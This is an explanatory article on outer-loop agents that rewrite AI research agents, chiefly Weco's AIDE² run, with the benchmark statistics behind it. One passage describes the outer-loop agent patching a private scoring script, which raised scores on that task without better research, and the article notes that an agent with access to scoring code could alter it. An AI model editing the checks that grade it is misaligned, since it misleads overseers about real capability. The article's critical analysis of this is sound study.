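# AI agents that rewrite other research agents: what automated AI research has and has not shown

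## What is an outer-loop agent, and what does it change?

An AI research agent is a program that does a narrow kind of research by trial and error. It changes a piece of code, runs an experiment to see whether the change helped, and uses the result to pick the next change. An outer-loop agent is a second program that tries to improve the research agent. It edits the research agent's code, runs the edited agent on test problems, and keeps the edit if the results get better. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed machines that design better machines since the 1960s, but working systems are only a few years old. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AIDE², which ran for eight days at the company Weco AI. The paper compares the agents AIDE² produced with one that Weco's staff had developed over two years.

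### Agents, harnesses and the inner loop

If someone asks a language model to speed up a sorting program, it returns text and stops. An *agent* is the same kind of model running in a loop with tools. It can write new code, run it, read the error message or timing, and decide what to do next, for as many rounds as its budget allows.

The ordinary code that makes this possible is called the *harness* (also called a scaffold). It controls what goes into each prompt, which earlier attempts the model sees again, which attempt it builds on and which checks a result has to pass. The harness does not include the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Suppose a harness puts the full record of earlier attempts into every prompt, and an engineer changes one function so that only the best three go in. The model is unchanged, but the agent may now search better or worse, and the engineer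 has to run it to find out.

In the *inner loop*, a research agent repeatedly edits a program and measures whether the program improved. One of the simplest examples is *autoresearch*, a small open-source project released in March 2026 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. Karpathy (2026) explains that only three of its files matter. `prepare.py` prepares the data and contains the code that measures results, and nobody edits it. `train.py` contains a small language model and everything needed to train it on one graphics processor (GPU), and the agent may change anything in it. `program.md` contains plain-text instructions that a human writes for the agent.

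The agent edits `train.py`, and training then runs for exactly five minutes. The measurement code computes the validation loss in bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the model would need to encode each byte of text it did not train on. The agent keeps the edit if the loss falls, and otherwise goes back to the previous version and tries something else. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the pattern's success to measuring results with one unambiguous number and to a time limit that stops any failed experiment from using up the budget. The limit also makes experiments comparable whatever the agent has changed, though only on the same hardware, because a faster GPU gets more training done in five minutes.

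Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, these changes sped up training by 11%. Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker because a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from previous experiments and look things up on the internet. The 11% speedup alone doesn't settle the dispute, which would require running an AutoML method on the same script with the same amount of computation.

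### Scores and chance

Autoresearch uses the same number to guide its search and to measure how well the search went. The online explainer *autoresearch* (An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, 2026) points out that the project makes no claim about held-out data and does not analyze variance. Both gaps matter more once a second agent makes decisions based on the results.

Suppose an agent is writing a program to predict house prices. It sees how well each version does on the same 1,000 houses, which is the *public score*. After a few hundred versions, the best one leads partly because it fits quirks of those houses. Someone then scores the final program on another 1,000 houses that the agent never saw, which gives the *private score*. An outer loop can use private scores to choose between agents, as AIDE² does. But picking the best of a hundred agents by private score starts to fit the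 quirks of that data too, so a fair test then needs a *held-out benchmark*, a set of tasks that played no part in the choice.

Chance is the other difficulty, because a language model's answers vary, so two runs of the same agent get different results. Researchers call each independent repeat a *seed*. *Rehearse* (2026), which studies how an agent should choose its next experiment, ran a version of Karpathy's loop for 100 experiments on each of five seeds. The loop improved on its starting script by 7.1% on average, while a variant that proposed several ideas and then ran the first one averaged 6.9%. Those two averages alone don't show that the variant is worse.

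The *standard error* is the typical chance error in a measured average. It equals the standard deviation of the individual results (a measure of their spread) divided by the square root of the number of runs. Suppose five runs give improvements of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9%. The average is 7%, the standard deviation is about 1.6 points, and the standard error is 1.6/√5, or about 0.7 points. A rival method that averaged 7.2% over five similar runs would be indistinguishable from this one, while a rival at 11% would almost certainly be better. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, which requires a lot of computing time when each run lasts all night.

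### The outer loop

In the *outer loop*, another agent repeatedly rewrites the inner agent and measures whether it does better research. With autoresearch, a person does this job by reading the log in the morning, rewriting the instructions in `program.md` and starting another night's run. Karpathy deliberately keeps the default file bare and says that one could keep revising it to find the instructions that give the fastest progress. An automated system replaces the person with an agent and usually lets it edit the harness code as well as the instructions.

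A whole night of autoresearch would give one measurement of one version of `program.md`. Testing 50 versions would take 50 nights on a single GPU, or 150 nights if each were tested on three seeds.

Some outer loops adjust the inner agent's search without rewriting how it works. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), one layer above Karpathy's cycle reads the full record of proposals and outcomes after every five experiments. It can then unfreeze settings that the search had frozen, or add a line of guidance that points the inner agent towards neglected ones. It cannot change how the inner agent generates proposals, the rule for accepting them or the structure of the loop. A further loop in the same system rewrites the search mechanism.

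The term "outer loop" does not yet have a settled meaning, so readers need to know what a particular loop edits to understand the label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses it for a nightly scheduler that sorts through reported software issues and hands each one to a repair agent, and nothing in that system rewrites an agent. In *SoL-Pi* (2026), the outer stage is a broad survey of 152 ideas for making a harness more efficient, and the inner stage develops the promising ones.

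### What a system can rewrite, and what stays fixed

A system can rewrite a product, such as a training script or a kernel (a short program that carries out one calculation on a GPU). Karpathy's Autoresearch improves a training script but leaves the agent unchanged. In response to the more excited reactions to the project, Kahn points out that the agent was tuning a different, much smaller model rather than itself.

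A system can also rewrite the agent that makes the product. *SoL-Pi* applies the usual cycle to a harness, proposing and implementing a change, running a fixed experiment, then keeping, revising or discarding the result. AIDE² also works at this level. A better agent is more useful than a better training script because the improvement carries over to every later problem, but the program that improved the agent does not itself get better at improving agents.

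That requires a system to rewrite the procedure that rewrites the agent. One way is to let an agent edit its own code, so that the agent and the procedure are the same program. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that keeps an archive of its own rewritten versions, works this way. Another way is to use an improved research agent as the outer-loop agent. In the main AIDE² run, the outer-loop agent was Weco's human-developed one throughout.

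Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as *recursive self-improvement*. Srikanth and colleagues use the term for any loop in which each accepted rewrite of an agent becomes the version that the next round edits. Wen (2026), in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, also requires that a gain strengthen the system's capacity to produce further gains, which repeated optimization alone does not establish. The stricter usage seems more useful, since an agent can be improved many times by an improver that never changes. According to Wen, existing systems have improved their own way of producing updates in limited settings, but nobody has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

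Even the more ambitious systems usually keep the model weights, tasks, scoring and budget fixed. In AIDE², each loop uses one language model throughout, every task has a dollar budget that covers both the model's output and the running of its code, and a fixed rule picks the agent with the best average private score. Without a fixed budget, an agent could look better simply by spending more, and an agent with access to the scoring code might change it instead of getting better at the tasks. Weights stay fixed mainly because of cost and access, though Srikanth and colleagues cite a few recent systems that adapt weights and harness together. When the weights are fixed, the outer loop can only get more out of an existing model.

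### From proof to testing

The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. His argument includes no method for a machine to tell a good redesign from a bad one.

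*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) supplied a very demanding method. A Gödel machine starts with a program for solving problems and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the known properties of its environment, and its utility, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Since leaving the code as it is would allow the search to continue, the proof also shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting to look for another.

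The machine has to ignore any rewrite that it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine will miss some useful rewrites, and with limited time it will miss many more. Schmidhuber was not worried, arguing that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". Engineering practice suggests otherwise. Nobody has axioms for proving that shorter prompts will make a language model a better programmer, but an engineer can try shorter prompts on fifty problems and count how many the model solves.

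Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, put testing in the place of proof. Their system revolves around an *improver*, a program $I$ that takes a task's scoring function $u$, a first solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns a better solution. The starting improver just asks the model for several candidates and returns the one with the highest score. An improver's own score is its average result over a set of tasks $D$:

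$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

An improver is also code with a score, so it can take itself as input. In each round, the current improver works on its own source code and returns the next improver, $I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$.

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string is labeled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. With GPT-4, average performance on fresh instances across five runs rose over the first few rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. One improver that had done well on the puzzle also beat the starting improver on five other tasks without further changes. It scored 75.1% against 21.2% on a logic problem called 3SAT, but only 22.1% against 20.6% on an assignment problem. These transfer figures are reported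 without standard errors.

Testing a change does not guarantee that it is an improvement, as a proof would. Zelikman and colleagues note that any change may make the improver worse, and that a worse improver can then make further harmful changes. They also rely on a hunch that a program good at improving solutions to puzzles will be good at improving itself, and they concede that this need not hold. They did not regard STOP as full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed, and in 2023 they did not believe that its scaffolds were better than those of human experts.

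### Why forecasters care

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity, and finds that the number has risen steeply while productivity has fallen. In its best-known example, keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to the blog Nintil, a later study by Böeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States.

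Srikanth and colleagues cite this trend as a motive for their work, because an agent that makes research more efficient could counteract it. How far depends on whether the agent can do so repeatedly. An 18-fold increase is a little more than four doublings, so a tool that doubled every chip researcher's output once would offset about one of them, and then the decline would resume. Bloom and colleagues measured industries, products and firms, and AI research may follow a different curve. Still, forecasts of accelerating progress, like Good's argument, require gains that continue as the easy ones run out, which a single better agent does not provide.

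## How does one agent rewrite another, and what did it come up with?

AIDE² begins with AIDE₀, a research agent that works but has few refinements. Srikanth and colleagues made it by removing the parts specific to machine learning from AIDE, which Weco designed for machine-learning engineering. AIDE was the original version of the agent Weco sells to engineers for optimizing their own code. AI Engineer, a conference series, describes that agent's method as a tree search over candidate programs.

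AIDE₀ takes a task's existing code as the root of a tree and adds a new program at each step. It can draft a fresh approach, debug a program that crashed, or improve one that works. A separate model call reads the output of each run and extracts the score, along with any useful feedback. AIDE₀ then builds on whichever program has the highest score. This greedy rule can keep it from developing a better approach. Suppose it drafts two planners for delivery routes, one scoring 64 and the other 58. It will keep improving the first, even if the second could have reached 90 with some work.

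### How AIDE² grades and replaces an agent

The outer loop needs one number for how good a research agent is. To get it, AIDE² runs the agent on a fixed set of tasks. On task $t$, agent $a$ writes its next program $x_i$ after looking at its earlier programs and their public scores:

$$x_i = a\big(x_{<i},\ r_t^{\text{pub}}(x_{<i})\big)$$

It repeats this until it has spent the task's dollar budget $b_t$. Then it hands in one program of its own choosing, $\hat{x}_t$, and separate code scores that program on private data. The agent's grade is the mean private score over all $T$ tasks:

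$$g(a) = \frac{r_1^{\text{priv}}(\hat{x}_1) + r_2^{\text{priv}}(\hat{x}_2) + \dots + r_T^{\text{priv}}(\hat{x}_T)}{T}$$

In practice, the system runs each task several times and averages the results, because one run can be lucky.

The outer loop has the same form, with agents in place of programs. At step $k$, the outer-loop agent $a^{\text{out}}$ reads the earlier agents and their grades and writes a new one:

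$$a_k = a^{\text{out}}\big(a_{<k},\ g(a_{<k})\big)$$

The rewriting agent creates each new agent by editing the incumbent, the agent with the highest grade so far, $a_k^* = \arg\max_{a \in a_{\le k}} g(a)$. If the new agent gets a higher grade, it becomes the incumbent, and the next edit starts from its code. Otherwise the incumbent stays.

Because the grade is an average, a rewrite can win while making the agent worse at most tasks. Suppose an incumbent scores 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70 on three tasks, for a grade of 0.70. A rewrite that scores 0.78, 0.75 and 0.69 has a grade of 0.74 and replaces it, although it lost ground on two tasks out of three. Srikanth and colleagues chose varied tasks to favor changes that help generally over tricks that suit one problem. The tasks come from three families:

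- Machine-learning engineering, where the agent trains a model to do well on some measure.
- Heuristic algorithm engineering, which resembles programming contests where entrants keep refining an approximate solution.
- Harness engineering, where the agent improves the prompts, context and feedback loops of another system built on a language model.

The outer loop may change almost anything in the inner agent, including how it picks the program to edit next, what it remembers and which program it submits. The outer loop cannot change the rule that picks the incumbent.

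AIDE-human, Weco's production agent, does the rewriting with Claude Opus 4.7, while every inner agent runs on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model. Weco tried more expensive models on the selection tasks, but at these budgets Gemini 3 Flash matched or slightly beat them. Grading a rewrite costs far more than writing it, so it makes sense to use the cheaper model for grading and the stronger one for rewriting, since a good idea could save a wasted grading run.

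### One rewrite, from proposal to acceptance

Srikanth and colleagues describe the final agent in detail but do not report what each accepted step changed. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller record of a similar system, in which a coding agent rewrote harnesses, and includes the agent's reasoning from one run. That run used TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 hard tasks that an agent must complete by typing commands into a terminal. It started from Terminus-KIRA, a strong human-written harness that passed 64.4% of the time in this search.

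In the first iteration, the coding agent read logs of earlier attempts and found that markers meant for the harness were leaking into the text the model saw. It guessed that these confused the model and sent it into endless loops. Its rewrite stripped out the markers and added a way to break the loops, but it also added a prompt telling the model to clean up after itself. The pass rate fell to 58.9%.

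In the second rewrite, the coding agent removed the requirement that the model confirm twice that it had finished, but kept the new cleanup prompt. Any check the model ran between the two confirmations had reset the process, so it could spend dozens of steps re-verifying a task it had already solved. The pass rate after this rewrite was 57.8%.

In the third iteration, the coding agent compared the two failures, which had different fixes but the same prompt. It concluded that the prompt's cleanup instruction was making the model delete files it still needed. The agent went back to the original prompt, kept only the marker and loop fixes, and got 63.3%. Three more attempts, which changed the completion procedure, the prompt and the waiting time, also did worse than the original.

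The seventh rewrite left all of that alone. It added about 80 lines of code that run one command before the model's first turn and put the output in the opening prompt. The command lists the working directory, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. The coding agent expected this to save three to five turns of looking around on tasks that need unusual software. This version was the best so far, and the next iteration built on it, much as AIDE² would have edited a new incumbent. The new harness did better than Terminus-KIRA on 7 of the 89 tasks, and all 7 needed specialized tools such as bioinformatics libraries or chess engines.

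The third step resembles what a good engineer does when two changes have gone in together and something breaks. But the pass rates behind it are weak evidence. They are all consistent with 90 attempts, so the 63.3% version probably failed just one more attempt than the original. With 90 attempts, the standard error on each rate is about five points, so the drop to 58.9% could be partly chance. Running both versions on the same tasks removes some of that noise, though probably not enough to confirm the diagnosis. The coding agent also had direct evidence from the logs, which supports its diagnosis better than the pass rates do.

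### The eight-day run

The main AIDE² run produced 99 proposals in eight days, about one every two hours. Seven became the incumbent, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Some proposals were too buggy to grade, and one early candidate scored only 0.565.

Each accepted rewrite raised the grade by about 0.011 on average. The run went through long stretches without progress, including the 21 proposals between steps 6 and 28 and another 21 between steps 63 and 85. Weco completed two more runs under the same protocol, which accepted two and four rewrites, fewer than the main run. The three runs averaged a little over four accepted rewrites.

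Grading on private data changed which rewrites the loop accepted. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score. A loop using public scores could have adopted some of them and built on changes that helped only on data the agent could see.

### How AIDE₈₅ chooses what to work on

AIDE₈₅, the agent that AIDE² accepted at step 85, has a new search policy. When it drafts a program, it follows one of five strategies, labeled conservative, aggressive rewrite, ensemble, tuned specialist and robust simple. Every later version of that program keeps the label. At each step, AIDE₈₅ picks a strategy and then improves the best program with that label, so it can work on a promising but immature approach while another one leads.

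To pick the strategy, it uses a *bandit* rule. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and the ones that have hardly had a try. AIDE₈₅ uses UCB1, a rule that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer analyzed in 2002. The documentation of FlashSpec, a tool that uses the same rule to choose between language models, gives the score of option $k$ as

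$$\text{score}_k = \hat{\mu}_k + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_k}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_k$ is the option's average result so far, $n_k$ is how many times the agent has tried it, $t$ is the total number of tries, and $c$ sets how strongly the rule favors exploration. The agent picks the option with the highest score.

Suppose the agent has taken 20 steps, 15 of them conservative with an average result of 0.70, and 5 of them aggressive rewrites with an average of 0.60. With $c = 1$, the conservative strategy scores 0.70 plus a bonus of 0.63, or 1.33, and the aggressive one scores 0.60 plus a bonus of 1.09, or 1.69. The agent therefore tries an aggressive rewrite, even though these have done worse on average. If aggressive rewrites continue to average 0.60, their bonus shrinks with each attempt, and after seven more the conservative strategy has the higher score.

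AIDE₈₅ follows UCB1 on about 70% of its steps. On the rest, it picks a strategy at random, with better odds for strategies whose best program scores higher. Every five steps, it also takes the best program from any strategy and improves it under a different one. This *fork* is for when the leading approach has stopped improving, so that more polishing would achieve little but a fresh draft would throw away a strong program.

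A language model can make these choices instead of a fixed formula. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that writes GPU kernels. In this system, a language model reads the archive of earlier attempts and decides which one to build on. Given equal running time, the system did better on 35 of 38 problems than a search that used a UCB-style rule. It did so by making 2.4 times as many correct attempts, so the result doesn't show that its individual choices were better.

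### Shorter prompts

The other large change affects what the model reads. AIDE₀ puts the code and output of every earlier program into each drafting or improvement prompt. If each program adds 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the hundredth prompt contains about 200,000 tokens, and the first hundred prompts together contain about 10 million. A summary limited to 4,000 tokens would reduce that total to 400,000. Since tokens count against a fixed budget, the agent can use the savings for more attempts.

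AIDE₈₅ replaces the full history with a short summary of the starting program and the most recent ones. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times smaller than AIDE₀'s on MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, and about 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench, which uses optimization problems from programming contests. Five of AIDE₀'s runs on FML-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, stopped early because the prompt no longer fit into the model's context window.

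A summary can leave out details the agent needs, such as how many times the same error has occurred. AIDE₈₅ therefore keeps a memory of failures. It adds up to three recurring error messages from this memory to the prompt, but only when at least 15% of the programs in a run have had bugs, so the prompt stays short on tasks where bugs are rare.

### Safeguards and a repaired script

AIDE₈₅ adds to every coding prompt a reminder that private data will decide the score, so the model should prefer approaches that generalize. It also asks the model again if the code it returns is under 40 characters.

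Another safeguard, meant to stop the agent from submitting a program that was merely lucky, has no effect on which program it selects. The rule lowers each program's score according to how far it is from the median of the top programs. Suppose the top three score 0.80, 0.76 and 0.75, and the penalty is half the distance from the median. The adjusted scores are 0.78, 0.76 and 0.745, so the order is unchanged. A penalty of any fixed fraction of the distance narrows the gaps between scores above the median and widens those below it, but no score overtakes another. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which program the agent selected. However, Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software agency's early account of Weco's July announcement, lists the safeguard, as "statistical outlier removal", among three layers of defense against reward hacking.

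The final addition to AIDE₈₅ is a small patch for a problem outside the agent. One task's private scoring script crashed on all of its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the patch prevents this. The outer-loop agent described it as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode". Srikanth and colleagues note that AIDE² repaired the script when it might have exploited it.

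The repair was sensible, but an agent with the patch can score higher on that task without being any better at research, since the crashes still affected agents without it. How much this contributed to the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 is unknown. The patch does not affect the held-out benchmarks, which have their own scoring code.

It is also unclear which of AIDE₈₅'s components produce the improvement. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the discovered agents are complex and hard to interpret, and that some parts may be left over from earlier steps. The penalty rule is an example of how that happens. The outer loop grades a whole agent at once, so a useless component can survive if it arrives alongside a useful one. Removing one component at a time and grading what remains could help show which ones matter.

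### Did the loop invent anything?

According to Noqta, Weco's own team had not implemented anything like the new search policy. That makes it new to Weco, but UCB1 was more than twenty years old and is a standard method for balancing exploration against refinement. The rejected proposals look familiar too. Srikanth and colleagues collected representative ones from all three runs and matched them with older methods. This is a selection:

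| Proposal | Older method it resembles | Grade relative to the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| A language model compares programs in pairs to pick a winner | Tournament selection | −0.090 |
| More exploration where scores vary most | UCB-V, a relative of UCB1 | −0.080 |
| A rule for when to stop refining and start again | Restart policies | −0.078 |
| A majority vote among solutions before handing one in | Bagging and self-consistency | −0.031 at best |
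| Separate populations of programs that occasionally exchange members | Island-model genetic algorithms | −0.021 |
| Exploration that declines over the run | Decaying ε-greedy search | −0.006 |
| Judging a program partly by how its descendants do | Monte Carlo tree search | −0.004 |
| Treating repeated returns to one program as a sign of overfitting | None found | −0.004 |

Only the last of these has no obvious precedent, and it is a small adjustment to a search rule. The others resemble earlier methods in concept, which doesn't prove that the model copied any particular one. But Opus 4.7 presumably learned about genetic algorithms and bandits from its training data, and the simplest explanation is that it drew on them.

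Weco's engineers had already dealt with much of the problem of long prompts in their production agent, AIDE-human. By the end of a held-out run, AIDE₀'s prompts were 3 to 14 times larger than AIDE-human's. AIDE₀ started without the engineers' solution, and the outer loop found its own, which made prompts 2.6 to 5.7 times smaller than AIDE-human's on three of the benchmarks. Some of the improvement over AIDE₀ therefore repeats what people had already achieved.

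The combination and the settings seem to be new: five named strategies as the arms of a bandit, a fork every five steps, and an error memory that switches on at 15%. A human engineer might well have thought of any one of these. The hard part is finding out which of many reasonable ideas helps a particular model under a particular budget, and AIDE² did that without supervision. It is fair to say that AIDE² recombined and tuned known methods, as a great deal of published machine-learning research does.

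The table is weaker evidence about which ideas don't work. Differences of 0.004 to 0.007 are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so the proposals in the last three rows may have been as good as the incumbent. Even the large drops apply to only one implementation of each idea. An island-model search with a bug or a badly chosen population size would score poorly even if the approach had merit. The case against voting is a bit stronger, since the loop tried several forms of it and kept none. The outer-loop agent's analyses consistently gave the reason that the extra model calls use up money that could pay for more search.

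### Does the design work with other models?

All the grading used Gemini 3 Flash, so AIDE₈₅ might have been just a set of workarounds for that model's weaknesses. To check, Srikanth and colleagues also ran AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ with two much more expensive models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. They raised the budget from $5 to $20 per run for all three models.

On ALE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ scored higher than AIDE₀ with every model. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 ± 22 (± standard error) in the new harness, AIDE₈₅, while Fable 5 scored 1,796 ± 24 in the old one, AIDE₀. A cheap model in the new harness thus matched a far more capable one in the old harness. It is less certain that the cheap model was ahead, since the 62-point gap is about 1.9 times its standard error.

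Changing the harness also raised the score more than increasing the budget did. At $5 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,536 with AIDE₀ and 1,790 with AIDE₈₅, a gain of 254 points. Raising the budget to $20 and extending the time limit added another 68 points to AIDE₈₅'s score.

Part of the advantage at $20 arises because AIDE₀'s prompts grow with each step, and a larger budget allows more steps. In 48 of its ALE-Bench runs, the prompt outgrew the context window and the run stopped. Those runs were scored on the best program found by then. Any harness that shortened its history could have avoided this, with or without a bandit rule.

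The gains on MLE-Bench were smaller. For Fable 5, the strongest of the three models there, the scores with AIDE₈₅ and AIDE₀ were within one standard error of each other. One possible reason is that Fable 5 already chooses well what to try next, so it has less need of a rule that forces variety. Another is that AIDE₀'s prompts grow much less on MLE-Bench than on ALE-Bench, so there was less waste to remove. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the first is right, some of what an outer loop discovers will become less useful as models improve, and the loop will have to run again for each new generation.

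### What other searches over harnesses found

Lee and colleagues used Meta-Harness on two problems besides TerminalBench-2. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rewrote the harnesses using Opus 4.6, and a typical search tested about 60 of them.

In one experiment, the harness selects which labeled examples a model is given before it classifies a new text. The best harness from the search averaged 48.6% accuracy over three datasets, against 40.9% for the best human-designed one, and used less than a quarter as much context. Accuracy rose from 29% to 45% at predicting criminal charges from case descriptions but fell from 16% to 14% on a chemistry dataset. On nine datasets not used in the search, the average lead shrank to 2.9 points.

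In the other experiment, the harness looks up solved problems that might help a model with olympiad mathematics. Across five models, scores were 4.7 points higher with the new harness than with no examples. Ordinary keyword search already gave 3.4 of those points, so the new harness added 1.3.

The gain on TerminalBench-2 was also modest. With Opus 4.6, the new harness passed 76.4% of the time and Terminus-KIRA 74.7%, a difference of one or two tasks. Even that lead is doubtful because the search used the same 89 tasks as the final test. Lee and colleagues defend this as standard practice on a small and expensive benchmark, and they checked the harness for code tailored to specific tasks.

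Their most useful result for anyone building an outer loop is that the rewriting agent did much better when it could read the full logs. When it saw only the earlier harnesses and their scores, the best harness it found for text classification reached 41.3% on the search tasks. The best result was 38.7% with written summaries added, and 56.7% with access to the full logs. The logs sit in files rather than in the agent's prompt, and the agent searches them for what it needs, opening about 82 files per iteration in the TerminalBench-2 run. The result therefore need not conflict with that of AIDE₈₅, which improved by reading less.

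*SoL-Pi* had a different aim, which was to make an agent cheaper without making it worse. The search began with a coding harness called Pi and tested changes in 535 practice environments, most of them based on real issues in software projects. A candidate had to keep its performance within limits fixed in advance and improve at least one measure of efficiency. Of the 152 original ideas, four mechanisms survived:

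- Action Fusion lets the model edit a file and run a command on it in one request.
- ObservationPack shows a long output in full twice, then replaces it with an excerpt that the model can expand.
- Online Context Compact shortens the history when a step of the plan is complete, if the expected savings exceed the cost.
- Evidence-Preserving Reducer has a cheaper model pick out the important lines of build and test logs.

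Action Fusion took 27 iterations. The research agent first estimated from old logs that combining the two actions could save 11.5% of tokens. The model did not reliably combine them when told to, so the research agent built the combined action into the tool. Without being asked, it also began tracking how often the model used the new action. On EdgeBench, a benchmark of 51 tasks not used in the search, Action Fusion alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's token use by 12%.

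Together, the four mechanisms cut costs by about a third. The average score fell from 44.8 to 42.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 44.8 to 42.2 with Opus 5, which the search had never used. *SoL-Pi* calls this comparable performance, which understates a loss of about 6%. On another benchmark, the cheaper harness solved 15 of 63 tasks and the original solved 18.

With Opus 5, three of the four mechanisms raised the score when used alone, and Action Fusion took it to 50.5, but the combination scored lower than any of them did individually. These results come without standard errors, so chance may explain some of the pattern, but it points to a trade-off in how to organize a search. Developing ideas separately allows many to run in parallel, but they may interfere with each other when combined. AIDE² tests each change on top of all the earlier accepted ones, which catches harmful combinations but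 forces the accepted changes to come one after another.

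## Did eight days of automated work beat two years of expert work?

Weco's automated run produced an agent, AIDE₈₅, that clearly beat the company's human-developed agent, AIDE-human, on one of four held-out benchmarks. AIDE₈₅ probably also won on a second, which consists of a single task, and the two agents tied on the other two. Srikanth and colleagues report that AIDE₈₅ "matches or exceeds" AIDE-human on all four, which is accurate but doesn't mean that it won on all four. The clear win came on a type of problem where AIDE-human, after two years of engineering, did no better than the stripped-down agent the run started from.

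### The four benchmarks

ALE-Bench uses problems from AtCoder, a Japanese site that hosts programming contests. Nobody can compute a perfect answer in the time allowed, so entrants compete to find the best approximate one. The score rates performance in a contest on a scale a little like the one in chess. MLE-Bench uses past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset. Its score is a percentile, so 0.70 means beating about 70% of entrants.

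In FML-Bench, an agent starts with an existing research codebase and tries to improve the method it implements. The tasks come from ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, causality and continual learning (learning new things without forgetting old ones). The score is the average improvement over the starting code, measured on test data and put on a common scale.

Weco based the last test on WeatherBench 2, a benchmark for global weather forecasts. The agent edits a *dynamical core*, the part of a weather model that uses the laws of physics to compute how the atmosphere moves. The test compares the core's forecasts for 1 to 15 days ahead with a reconstruction of the actual weather, and gives credit for beating a forecast that the weather won't change. The reported number is the gain over the unedited core, so it doesn't show how the edited core would rank against the best forecasting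 systems.

Within each benchmark, every agent used the same language model and had the same limits. On ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench, each run had a $5 budget with Gemini 3 Flash, the model AIDE² used when it chose between agents. On the weather task, each run had a $15 budget with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On FML-Bench, each run had 100 steps with GPT-5.4 and no dollar limit. Weco used the smaller versions of ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench that their creators recommend, which contain 10 of ALE-Bench's 40 contest problems and 22 of MLE-Bench's 75 competitions.

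The table gives average scores with their standard errors. The last column is AIDE₈₅'s lead over AIDE-human, measured in standard errors.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Seeds per task | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | AIDE-human | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 10 | 10 | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 | 7.7 |
| MLE-Bench (percentile) | 22 | 3 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 1.1 |
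| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 1 | 3 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 2.0 |
| FML-Bench (improvement, %) | 18 | 3 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.2 |

### Which gaps are wins

To get the last column, divide the gap between two averages $m_1$ and $m_2$ by the standard error of the gap, which combines their separate standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$:

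$$\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}$$

On ALE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ leads by 1790 − 1511 = 279 points. The standard error of that difference is √(9² + 35²), or about 36, so the lead is 7.7 standard errors, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The standard errors seem to measure how much an agent's results vary when it repeats the same tasks. Srikanth and colleagues say so for one of their FML-Bench comparisons, where they calculate the error from the three seeds' averages. If they did the same for ALE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ would almost certainly win again in a rerun of these ten problems, but its lead on ten other contest problems could be quite different.

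The results on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are both statistical ties. On MLE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ leads by 1.4 percentage points, or about 14 places in a competition with 1,000 entrants. With only three seeds, two equally good agents would differ by at least this much about a third of the time. On FML-Bench, the gap of 0.3 points is a fifth of its standard error.

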